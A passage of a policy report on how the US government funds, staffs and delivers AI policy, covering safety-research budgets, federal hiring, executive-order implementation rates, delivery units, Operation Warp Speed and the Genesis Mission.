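Nobody has a reliable figure for current federal spending on AI. The government's count of civilian AI research came to roughly $2–3 billion a year in Biden's last budgets, depending on whether it included AI projects inside other computing programmes. The count leaves out most military work and has no separate line for safety. A Senate working group proposed $32 billion a year for civilian AI by 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*, but that covered cybersecurity, testing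 facilities and help for small businesses as well as research. Individual safety programmes have been far smaller. In 2023 NSF awarded about $11 million for research on safe AI, some of it from private donors.

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for considerably more coordination. It recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with help from CAISI and NSF. It also wanted the next national plan for AI research to prioritise these subjects, and proposed an event where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. The Action Plan gave no funding figures for these proposals.

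Two months later, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) listed interpretability, controllability, robustness and security among the areas of emphasis for AI research. An official could cite that sentence to OMB to justify funding such work. The July 2026 memo has no equivalent sentence. Its AI priorities mostly concern using AI for science, including the Genesis Mission, though an official could still justify some safety research under its headings for mathematics and computer science.

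The omission is odd, because Kratsios and Vought signed the memo only seven weeks after Trump's order on the security of advanced AI. They may think companies and security agencies will handle the problem. The omission gives safety research a weaker claim on the 2028 budget than it had on the 2027 one.

NSF, an obvious partner for this research, has also had trouble protecting its existing grants. At a September 2025 hearing, the Democratic senator Tammy Baldwin told Kratsios that the administration had cancelled more than $800 million in NSF grants (Senate Commerce Committee, *AI've Got a Plan*, 2026). Her figure covers all fields, not just AI, but researchers who have seen colleagues lose grants will be more reluctant to build a laboratory around a new federal programme.

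A coordinated programme would need at least five things:

1. A definition that separates new work from old. Suppose agencies report $200 million of AI safety research in one year and $300 million in the next. If $60 million of the increase is older cybersecurity research under a new label, the real growth is 20%, not 50%. The crosscut should have a separate column for projects that an agency has reclassified.
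2. A White House official who will defend increases, as Kalil and Lane did. Agencies have already sent in their requests for 2028, but Trump can still add a programme before the budget goes to Congress.
3. A shared way to award grants. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* suggests a single call for proposals that several agencies accept, with a written agreement that lets any of them fund a proposal. A researcher could then apply once, and DARPA could pay for a project that NSF liked but couldn't afford.
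4. A small coordinating office with its own appropriation. This would remove the incentive to under-report, and the office could check each year whether the research still matched the most serious risks.
5. Access to computing power and to the inside of capable models. The Action Plan proposes getting more of both from companies through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme for academic researchers. Without that access, many of the grants would go to studies of models that are already out of date.

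### Whether companies will pay for it anyway

One objection to such a programme is that AI companies have more money, better computers and many of the leading researchers. They also have a commercial reason to do the work, since a model that leaks customers' data or ignores instructions is hard to sell. Kratsios and Vought reason similarly about AI in general. They don't want the Genesis Mission to crowd fields "where private capital is already abundant", and they want agencies to fund what industry is unlikely to do on its own.

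That rule is sensible, and it excludes some safety research. Taxpayers don't need to pay for making a company's chatbot harder to trick, because the company will do that to protect its product. Lane and Kalil argued for funding nanotechnology mainly because some research takes 20 years and companies won't wait that long. That argument is also less persuasive for AI, where useful results can arrive within months.

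Companies have weak reasons to fund some of the work. A method for measuring whether a model is deceptive helps every competitor, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. A company also decides which of its findings to publish and has little incentive to look hard for a result that would delay its own release, so outsiders need to be able to repeat its experiments. Protecting models from foreign intelligence services may require secret information that companies don't have. Federal grants also train people who can later judge companies' claims for the government.

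The objection is a good reason to keep the programme narrow and spend most of the money on measurement, independent replication and security. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research, so agencies should ask them before deciding what is missing.

### Finding the staff

An agency with money for AI research still has to find people who understand it. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, describes why hiring them is difficult. The top salary on the standard federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses can normally raise that to no more than $250,600. The median software engineer at a leading AI company earned more than $500,000. Conflict-of-interest rules may also require new officials to sell their shares in technology companies.

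Hiring is slow because the normal rules require agencies to rank candidates formally. The Office of Personnel Management lets agencies skip most of this process for technical AI jobs until 2028. Mahmood thinks attracting good candidates is now harder than selecting them. He blames pay, diversity programmes and strong job protections, but his evidence about pay is much stronger than his evidence about the other two.

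Agencies can avoid some of these problems by borrowing people:

- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres can lend staff to an agency and share the cost. Companies can't use this route.
- The Defense Department has a separate exchange scheme for company employees. Mahmood wants Congress to extend it to AI jobs in other departments.
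- Experts can become special government employees, as David Sacks did, and keep their private jobs.

The US Tech Force is the administration's attempt to recruit on a larger scale. The Office of Personnel Management announced it in December 2025, with plans for cohorts of 1,000 fellows who would spend one or two years in technical jobs. Most large agencies would get a team of 30 to 40, with managers from the private sector. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, but Defense One reported that only ten had started by late May 2026.

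Judging by those numbers, the shortage of interested people seems less serious than the delay in getting them into jobs. But expressing interest is much easier than applying, and many of the 35,000 may have lacked the right skills. Money could also be part of the problem, because agencies have to pay the fellows from their own budgets. Mahmood proposes that Congress provide $50 million to cover a third of their salaries. For a full cohort, that comes to $50,000 each, which would make fellows noticeably cheaper for agencies with tight budgets.

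He also proposes two other ways to bring in experts. A Tech Force Reserve, starting with $100 million at the Defense Department, would let people work for the government part-time without leaving their companies. A "Highly Qualified AI Experts" programme would let each agency hire up to 20 people outside the normal hiring rules and pay scale, as the Defense Department can already do for a limited number of specialists.

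For sensitive work, hiring twenty well-paid experts is a better idea than using reservists. The experts would work only for the government, and twenty of them would make a big difference to a small testing office. A reservist who spends most of the year at one AI company shouldn't evaluate its models or its competitors', which rules out some of the jobs where agencies need help most. Reservists would be more useful for tasks such as improving an agency's own software.

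Short appointments also fit badly with the budget cycle. A fellow who started a one-year term when the July 2026 memo came out would leave before the 2028 money arrived. Each team therefore needs at least one permanent official who can write the request, defend it to OMB and stay to manage the grants.

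## Getting agencies to deliver

An agency can have a clear assignment, enough money and the right staff and still not finish the job, because it has many other instructions to carry out. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive branch oversight groups with a role in agencies' use of AI. Officials with that many instructions will mostly work on the ones that somebody keeps asking about.

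### Following up

Tom Kalil's team at OSTP kept a whiteboard of mottos, and one of them was "People never follow up." Kalil told Statecraft that, in the usual failure, White House staff would agree on something with an agency official and assume the work was under way, but the official would run into an obstacle and not mention it. An agency that heard from the White House only once about a subject might also decide the subject wasn't a priority.

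Kalil's remedy is for the people in a meeting to agree on the very next step before it ends. The White House official tells the other person that they can call if anything gets in the way. If no call comes, the official gets in touch, asks how the work is going and offers to help.

Suppose CAISI agrees to test a model and then finds that the test requires a secure computer at an Energy Department laboratory. CAISI's staff might spend six weeks emailing people who have no reason to hurry. If a White House official checked in after one week and learned of the problem, they could call the laboratory's superiors that afternoon.

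Another motto was "If you want people to do something, make it easy." When Kalil wanted an agency to take on a subject, he asked whether it had an expert. If it didn't, he asked whether it could afford to hire one, and if it couldn't, whether it would provide a desk and a phone for someone it didn't have to pay. When he needed his boss to persuade a cabinet member, he drafted the email for him to send.

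Making it easy for an agency to act takes detailed knowledge of that agency. Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that DARPA ends its projects after about four years, so around a quarter of its budget is free for new ones each year. The National Science Foundation funds physics indefinitely, so it generally needs extra money to start something new. At DARPA, the scarce resource is a person who can design a programme and defend it to the director. An official who wanted DARPA to start the interpretability and control research described in the AI Action Plan should therefore bring a good candidate to run it.

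Kalil also used meetings as artificial deadlines. President Obama wanted science fair winners to visit the White House as champion sports teams do, and Kalil's staff used the weeks before the event to collect promises of support for science education from outside organisations. An event with the president makes people finish things, but it can also attract promises that nobody intends to keep afterwards, so someone has to check with the organisations a few months later.

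These methods work best on officials who are willing to act but stuck. They are less useful with a department that thinks the task is a mistake or belongs to it alone, because practical help, such as drafting an email for it, won't change its mind.

### How disputes reach the president

For security matters, there is a fixed route for disagreements. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, set up a ladder of committees in 1989 that later presidents have kept under various names:

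1. A working-level committee on one subject, usually chaired by a member of the NSC staff, with officials a few ranks below the head of each department.
2. The Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials.
3. The Principals Committee, in which cabinet members meet without the president.
4. The president, who decides at a full NSC meeting or from a memo that sets out the options.

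Most questions should be settled at the first or second level of committee. A committee that can't agree is supposed to write down the disagreement and send it to the next level. The National Economic Council uses similar committees for economic policy.

Escalation stalls when a committee neither settles a dispute nor sends it to the next level. A chair may see disagreement as a personal failure and look for wording everyone can accept, which often obliges nobody to do anything. Deputies may ask for another paper, then one more a month later. Cabinet members travel a lot, and a department that benefits from delay can send a substitute who has no authority to agree.

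The best-known case of delay came before the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 25 January that year, Richard Clarke, the NSC's counterterrorism chief, asked in writing for an urgent meeting of the principals on al-Qaeda. The deputies took up the subject first, in April. The CIA and the Defense Department disagreed for months about who should pay for and operate armed drones over Afghanistan. The principals finally met on 4 September. An earlier meeting might not have prevented the attacks, but more than seven months is far too long to wait for a meeting requested as urgent.

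Trump kept the three levels of committees in a memorandum he signed on his first day back in office, but he cut the NSC's staff sharply in May 2025, which left fewer people to run the lower committees. A year later, in the dispute over testing frontier models, officials mostly bypassed the committees and took their cases directly to Wiles or Trump. This is quick, but officials who lose have good reason to try again soon after.

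A time limit at each level would prevent much of the delay in settling disputes between agencies. For an urgent AI question, the working-level committee might have five days and the deputies three, after which the dispute moves to the next level even if the paper describing it isn't ready. The paper should fit on two pages and give each side's position in that side's own words. Whoever decides should then put the decision in writing, because officials who argued against it tend to remember it differently.

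### How often agencies respond to executive orders

President Truman predicted that his successor, General Eisenhower, would say "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened (quoted in Mayer 2001, *With the Stroke of a Pen*). Kennedy (2014), in *'Do This! Do That!' and Nothing Will Happen*, tested how far this was true by tracing how ten agencies responded to executive orders.

*Executive orders are not always effective* (2014), Kennedy's summary, reports how often agencies responded to executive orders from 1989 to 2011. Kennedy counted a response when an agency published a final regulation that cited the order as part of its authority. On average, the probability of a response was slightly under 2.5%. It rose to about 8.5% if the order named the agency, about 35% if it asked for a formal rule, and more than 67% if it did both.

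As Kennedy points out, many orders need no regulation, such as those that create an advisory committee, so the 2.5% figure doesn't mean that agencies ignored 97% of their orders. By his measure, Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, would count as no response to Executive Order 14409, because the Treasury didn't need a regulation to start it. The more useful finding is that, among orders that did ask for a rule, naming the agency raised the chance of getting one from 35% to 67%, though about a third of those requests still failed.

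Kennedy also found that agencies responded less when their head disagreed with the president and when political appointees made up a larger share of the staff. An agency's general ideology and the complexity of its structure made no noticeable difference. He suggests that appointees may manage less competently than career officials but says he didn't test this. If he is right, a president who fills a technical office with loyal supporters may get less done.

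For his 2021 book *By Executive Order*, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige used the files of presidents and their budget office to study how orders are written. He found that agencies drafted many orders themselves and changed others during clearance, and that some drafts were never issued because departments objected. An order is therefore often the result of bargaining between the president and the agencies that will have to carry it out.

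Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, tested whether that bargaining affects delivery, again by looking for a final rule, this time for 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Keeping an agency out of the drafting made little difference by itself, but agencies whose structure protects them from presidential control responded less to orders written without them. Specific instructions helped, as did an agency's capacity to do the work.

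Those findings only partly support the view that every department must take part in drafting. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead under Executive Order 14409, and the president can dismiss their heads at will. Skipping their review in May 2026 probably harmed the quality of the text more than their willingness to obey it. A White House that wants help from a regulatory commission has a stronger reason to consult it early.

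### The AI directives of 2019 and 2020

Regulations are a narrow measure, so Stanford University researchers searched in late 2022 for public evidence on every requirement in three AI directives from Trump's first term. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) covers 45 requirements. Of these, 39 came from two executive orders, one on American leadership in AI and one on trustworthy AI in government. The other six came from the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020.

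| | Requirements | Done | Not done | Could not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order, February 2019 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI order, December 2020 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act, 2020 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The article gives percentages, from which these counts follow. (Its own table has the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" the wrong way round, and its text counts 11 requirements as done, but only 12 fits the other figures.)

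Agencies had verifiably done about 27% of what the directives required. For most of the rest, nobody outside the government could tell whether the work had been done. In the two orders, agencies more often met requirements that asked for a specific product by a date. But they did worse on Congress's requirements than on the president's, missing all four of the dated ones in the Act. The Office of Personnel Management, for example, missed deadlines for creating a job category for AI specialists and estimating how many each agency needed.

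Agency plans that count as complying with an order can differ greatly in quality. The leadership order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan for applying those powers to AI. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish one, five did. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and 12 priorities for using AI. The Energy Department also counts as having complied, although its plan had "None" in every section.

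The other order required agencies to publish a list of the ways they used AI. Lawrence and colleagues found that 23 of 49 agencies already known to use AI hadn't done so. Homeland Security published a list but left out the facial recognition system that its border agency uses on travellers, although the border agency has a public website about the system.

The researchers blame a shortage of expertise and committed leaders, which vague instructions made worse. The orders didn't make clear which agencies they covered, how broadly to read the definition of AI, or whether an agency with nothing to report had to say so. Timing may also have contributed, because Trump signed the second order after losing the 2020 election, when officials had good reason to wait for his successor.

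Publishing the results seems to have helped. After the first version of the study came out in December 2022, at least eight more agencies, including the Treasury and the Transportation Department, posted a list or an explanation. Some may have been about to do so anyway, but few agency heads want to be near the bottom of a public table showing which agencies have complied, and such a table takes little effort to produce.

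### What counts as done under Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of October 2023 had a better record, partly because it defined tasks and deadlines more clearly. The best example is guidance on how agencies should use AI. The AI in Government Act had told OMB to issue this guidance by October 2021, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported in December 2023 that OMB still hadn't done so. Biden's order gave OMB 150 days, and OMB issued its main memorandum on 28 March 2024, the day it was due. The order's wording explains only part of this improvement, because by then the White House AI Council was checking on progress and ChatGPT had made AI far more important to everyone involved.

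GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 of the order's requirements and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. The choice of requirements helps explain this result. GAO picked ones that were due within 150 days, affected the whole government and had clear products, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says Some Requirements Under Trustworthy AI EO Have Been Achieved*. For several of them, the White House only had to set up a group, such as the AI Council.

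Stanford's researchers followed all 150 requirements that they found in the order. After 180 days, the White House announced that agencies had completed everything due by then, which came to 69 tasks. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* looked for evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheets. It confirmed 49 tasks as fully done and 11 as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other nine. The completion rate therefore depends on the rule for counting:

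| What counts as done | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the White House reported as complete | 69 of 69 | 100% |
| Tasks with public evidence of full or partial work | 60 of 69 | 87% |
| Fully done tasks, leaving out those with no evidence either way | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| Only tasks with public evidence of full completion | 49 of 69 | 71% |

All four figures describe the same work on the same day. Under the White House's rule, a task counts as complete if an official says it is. The strictest rule counts secret work as unfinished and marks down tasks with no end point, such as keeping enough visa appointments available for AI experts. The true number of completed tasks was probably between 49 and 69.

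Homeland Security had good reason to withhold the details of agencies' assessments of how AI could endanger critical infrastructure, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. The Transportation Department had no such reason to withhold evidence that it had set up its new working group on AI, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) found none beyond the White House fact sheet. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the Trump White House has since made a similar claim that outsiders can't check, this time about the testing framework under Executive Order 14409.

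Stanford's strict measure counted 52% of the tasks due at 90 days as complete, and 71% of those due at 180 days. The tracker can't show whether agencies got better at finishing tasks or only at announcing them. For secret work, the White House could let GAO or the inspectors general, agencies' internal watchdogs, read the product and publish one line saying whether it exists and meets the instruction.

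Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so nobody will ever have a complete record for all 150 tasks.

### The AI Action Plan after a year

The best public count for Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes from a Washington research institution. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the plan's recommendations as they stood on 27 August 2026. It counted 103 of them:

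- Agencies had completed a public product for seven.
- They had partly implemented 54.
- Work was in progress on nine.
- For 33, the reviewers could not verify anything from public sources.

Critics can therefore point to the 7% of the plan that the administration had completed, and supporters to the 68% on which it had made progress. The total number of actions is also open to dispute, since GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* follows the White House in citing more than 90. The Wilson Center's review is broadly sympathetic to the plan, so its low count of completed items doesn't reflect a hostile reading.

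CAISI published evaluations of several Chinese models, one of them with its British counterpart, but the public record doesn't show whether any agency has used the results to decide what to buy. The Energy Department identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres and chose four for a first round. A developer was negotiating a lease on one of them, in South Carolina. The review found no completed data centre and no new electricity that it could attribute to the plan. The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its programme to export American AI technology and had not publicly named any winning package.

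Work on DNA screening had hardly progressed. The reviewers found no new government-wide framework to replace the one from 2024, and no system for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. A few agencies could do most of that work without a new law.

The Wilson Center concludes that the plan did best where one department could meet a recommendation by issuing a document. It did worse where the work needed construction, money from Congress, or several agencies working together for a long time. A second year should help with construction, which is slow, but time alone won't make agencies work together better.

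Weak supervision may be part of the problem. The OECD's database of AI policies lists OSTP as the plan's coordinator, with the special adviser for AI and crypto and the national security adviser overseeing it. But the AI and crypto post was empty for six months after Sacks left. The plan also gave agencies few deadlines, so most items had no obvious date when someone had to check on them.

These results don't show that Biden's agencies were better at delivering than Trump's. Stanford's percentages cover only tasks whose deadlines had passed, and many of those were to write reports and guidelines. The Wilson Center looked at every recommendation, including some that depend on power lines and foreign governments. Priorities have also changed since 2025. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, note that the White House's response to security weaknesses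 has moved away from the plan, so an agency may have been right not to act on some items.

### Delivery units

Tony Blair tried more systematic follow-up after his re-election as British prime minister in 2001. He set up a delivery unit of about 40 people under Michael Barber, a former education adviser. It tracked only around 20 targets, in health, education, crime and transport.

For each target, the department had to draw a line from the current figure to the promised one, with points along the way. Barber's staff compared the real figures with that line. When a target fell behind, they visited hospitals or schools to find out why. They also rated how likely each department was to succeed. Every couple of months Blair went through the results with the responsible minister, who knew that Blair would see the same graph.

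The method had some clear successes. The share of patients who left English emergency departments within four hours of arriving rose from under 80% in 2002 to about 98% in 2005. The economist Carol Propper and colleagues compared waiting lists for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland, which didn't put its hospitals under the same pressure, and found that long waits fell more in England. That comparison tests the whole system of targets and penalties, and Barber's unit was only part of that system.

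Targets also encouraged cheating. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who studied the English health targets, described hospitals that left patients in ambulances outside so that the four-hour clock wouldn't start. Other hospitals brought in extra staff for the week when the government measured them. Blair's successor, Gordon Brown, kept the unit, but David Cameron's government closed it in 2010. Cameron had a new implementation unit within two years, which suggests he found he needed one.

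The British government now applies a lighter version to AI. In January 2026 it reported that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments in its AI plan (*AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026). The prime minister's data science team built a public dashboard that covers each action (The Stack, *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far*). The government assesses its own progress, but outsiders can look up an action and dispute the assessment.

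A delivery unit for American AI policy could be as small as ten people in OMB, with the chief of staff's backing. They could track five or six measures, such as the number of days CAISI takes to test a model, or the share of serious flaws reported to Gold Eagle that have a fix within two weeks. They should include at least one measure that is hard to fake and occasionally change how they sample the data.

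The main objection is that hospital waits change slowly, while AI priorities can change in a month. Targets chosen in January 2026 would probably not have accounted for Mythos. A unit would therefore suit repeated work, such as testing, patching and hiring, and would have to drop targets quickly when they stopped mattering. It would do little to settle a dispute about whether to test models at all.

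### Cross-agency priority goals

The United States already has a law for getting agencies to deliver on shared goals. The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 requires OMB to set a few cross-agency goals at least every four years. Each goal has a named leader, OMB reviews progress every quarter, and the government publishes the results.

The goals have made someone responsible for some neglected problems. GAO's reviews in the mid-2010s found that OMB had improved its support for the goal teams, but that some teams still lacked good measures or quarterly targets. A goal leader usually has another full-time job. Like a White House coordinator, the leader can't control other agencies' budgets, and has less access to the president than a coordinator does.

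Cybersecurity shows the system's strengths and limits. From 2012, one cross-agency goal was to get federal employees to log in with a physical card or something equally secure instead of just a password. Three years later, only 42% of users in civilian agencies did so. Public figures showed that the Office of Personnel Management was among the worst agencies. In June 2015, that office revealed that hackers had stolen personal records from its systems, which were eventually found to cover more than 21 million people.

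The White House then ordered a 30-day "sprint". Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, collected agencies' figures and reported them to senior officials. Use of secure logins in civilian agencies rose from 42% to 72% within weeks. Agencies could evidently have moved much faster all along. The quarterly reviews had revealed the problem, but nobody senior enough acted on them until after the theft.

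An AI goal would face the same risk. If OMB set a goal for how quickly agencies patch serious flaws, the president or the chief of staff would need to look at the slowest agencies' results each quarter and call the heads of those agencies.

### Signs that delivery is failing

A White House official can usually see a failure coming well before the final deadline. Three signs are especially common.

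**Agencies write reports instead of making decisions.** A report is useful when it informs a decision that someone is waiting to make. The official who commissions it should be able to name that decision, who will make it and when. If the report's main recommendation is a working group, and the working group's first product is another report, the agencies probably disagree about something that nobody has raised with more senior officials.

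**Deadlines slip without anyone asking why.** In February 2019, Trump ordered OMB to advise agencies on regulating AI, after which the agencies were to write their own plans. OMB issued its memo about 16 months late, in November 2020, so the agencies' plans weren't due until May 2021, four months after Trump had left office. When the first task in a chain is late, there is less time for the rest. It is fairly normal to move a deadline and explain why, but when one passes and nobody mentions it, every agency concludes that the other deadlines don't matter either.

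**Officials count activity as an outcome.** Meetings held, applications received and people trained are easy to count and always go up. On 3 December 2026 the chairs of the Super Intelligence Force and AI company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their voluntary accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Having deadlines is an improvement, but a company can hire an auditor by 31 December and give that auditor very little to examine. In January, Clayton's staff should ask which models the auditors have examined, what they found, and what the companies changed in response.

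## Running a large technical programme against a deadline

Regular follow-up can speed up work that agencies already do. When a priority requires something no agency is set up to produce, a president can start a crash programme with its own manager, budget and deadline. The best recent American example is Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme of 2020. The Genesis Mission, Trump's programme to use AI for science, has similar ambitions but works very differently.

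### Operation Warp Speed

Trump announced Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The mumps vaccine, the fastest developed until then, had taken about four years.

The programme had two leaders. Moncef Slaoui, who had run vaccine research at the drug company GSK, was the chief adviser and chose which vaccines to back. General Gustave Perna, head of the Army's supply command, was the chief operating officer and dealt with factories, materials and deliveries. Both answered to a board under the health and defence secretaries.

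Shared leadership caused trouble in Executive Order 14409 but worked well here because the two jobs barely overlapped. The departments also needed each other. Health had the vaccine experts and most of the money, and Defense had contracting officers and logistics staff. The arrangement still had flaws. Slaoui kept his GSK shares although GSK was a partner in one of the vaccines, and Perna had to apologise in December 2020 for promising states more doses than he could send.

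#### Six vaccines

Nobody knew in May 2020 which vaccine would work. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how officials therefore backed candidates that provoke immunity in different ways, so that one scientific failure would not end the programme.

| Developer | Type | First large US order | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | 100 million doses, $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
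| Moderna | mRNA | 100 million doses, $1.5 billion | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | 100 million doses, $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 300 million doses, up to $1.2 billion | None |
| Novavax | Protein | 100 million doses, $1.6 billion | 13 July 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | 100 million doses, up to $2.1 billion | None |

(Some of these prices include trials and factory work, so they don't give a fair comparison of the cost per dose.)

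If officials had backed only the two protein vaccines, which use the most established of the three methods, Americans would have waited until July 2022 for a vaccine.

#### Paying before approval

Companies normally wait for good trial results before paying for large-scale production. Under Warp Speed, the government paid several companies to produce doses while the trials were still running, and would have thrown the doses away if a vaccine had failed. This risked money more than safety. GAO found that development followed traditional practices with some adaptations, such as overlapping human trial phases with each other and with animal studies.

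Unlike Moderna, Pfizer took no US government money to develop its vaccine, and the government promised to buy the vaccine only if regulators authorised it. Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government. Warp Speed therefore deserves less credit for Pfizer's vaccine than for Moderna's.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decided whether to authorise the vaccines, stayed outside the programme. Peter Marks, the FDA official who had helped think up Warp Speed, left the programme within days so he could review the results. In October 2020 the FDA asked for about two months of safety data after vaccination, which in practice ruled out the authorisation Trump had wanted before the November election.

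#### Defence contracting

The Defense Department's contracting staff handled many of the deals. They often used "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules and can be ready in weeks. But those rules also protect the public, for example by giving the government rights in inventions it has paid for.

Officials also used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine companies priority for supplies. They had done this for 18 supply contracts by December 2020, according to FDAnews' *Vaccine Developers Face Challenges in Scaling Up Manufacturing*, a summary of GAO's findings. One vaccine factory was waiting four to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. The Army Corps of Engineers supervised construction to expand other factories.

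#### Doses and dates

Warp Speed delivered its first doses several weeks before its target date, but reaching 300 million doses took longer. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, and deliveries passed 300 million around the end of April. A contractor's factory in Baltimore spoiled up to 15 million doses' worth of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Officials had budgeted about $18 billion for the programme by October 2020.

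Vaccinating people went worse at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December, but fewer than three million had received a dose by then. Warp Speed delivered vaccine to the states, which had to give the injections with little extra money until Congress provided more at the end of that month.

### Why it worked

Three conditions explain most of the success:

1. A measurable goal. Anyone could count doses, and the FDA decided what counted as a vaccine.
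2. Ready science. By 2017, government scientists and their partners had worked out how to stabilise the key protein of a related coronavirus for use in a vaccine. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, two months before Warp Speed existed.
3. Emergency money. Congress had provided billions of dollars that spring for broad purposes. Health officials also used about $10 billion from a fund for hospitals and other health providers.

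The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much the second condition matters. In 1984 the health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The government has since spent many billions on the search, and there is still no vaccine. HIV changes too fast for the methods scientists have tried, and a manager like Perna could not have solved that problem.

### The Genesis Mission

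Trump's order of 24 November 2025, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs. The effort centres on a platform that connects the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories with AI models, so researchers can run experiments and simulations much faster.

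The Energy Secretary carries out the mission within his department and delegates the daily work to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. The president's science adviser, Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Gil therefore has a workforce and laboratories, but he can't direct the National Institutes of Health or the Defense Department.

#### The deadlines

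The order has six main deadlines, and the public record is clear for only some of them:

- 23 January 2026: send the White House a list of at least 20 scientific challenges. The department published 26 in February, as Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported. With additions from other agencies, there are now 33.
- 22 February: identify the computing resources available. The order didn't require a public list.
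- 24 March: choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data securely. Three days later, slides in the Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) described a group that was still devising the cybersecurity and user-vetting plan, so at least part of this work was probably late.
- 22 July: review the laboratories that can run AI-directed experiments with robots. Again, the order didn't require publication.
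- 21 August: "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge. The department did so a month early, on 22 July.
- 24 November: report to the president on the first year. The department published a fact sheet that day, but the report itself goes to Trump through Kratsios and OMB.

FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the July demonstration was a recorded video and that some people in the audience were disappointed. The video showed researchers choosing a commercial AI model and starting work without waiting for a purchase to go through. Staff spent months on the technical and administrative problems of building a single login for every laboratory and partner. Both features are useful, but a video can't show how well the platform works for hundreds of teams.

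#### Money

Warp Speed's managers began with billions of dollars, whereas Trump's Genesis order committed no money. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood called it a redirection of existing investments. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that some of the first $320 million in awards, made in December 2025, went to projects for which the department had invited applications in 2024. Congress had separately provided $265 million for related AI work in a budget law in July 2025.

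The programme has since grown. A call for proposals in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects and national laboratories lead 87, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest, a three-year project worth $60 million, aims to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million.

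Two much larger totals need careful interpretation. In July, the White House announced more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies. The Defense Department's share includes more than $1.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*), so that amount depends on the year's budget. In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis*). The pledges are for AI tools and computing credits, which cost a supplier less than the same amount in cash.

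*Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) explains that companies contribute to the mission in the hope of later revenue. Warp Speed, by contrast, promised companies a sale before they had a product. A company giving away credits can cut back if its priorities change, and Gil would have little power to stop it.

Both chambers of Congress turned down a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November capped Genesis work across three offices at about $468 million, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding". In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he disputes reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis.

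#### Computers and results

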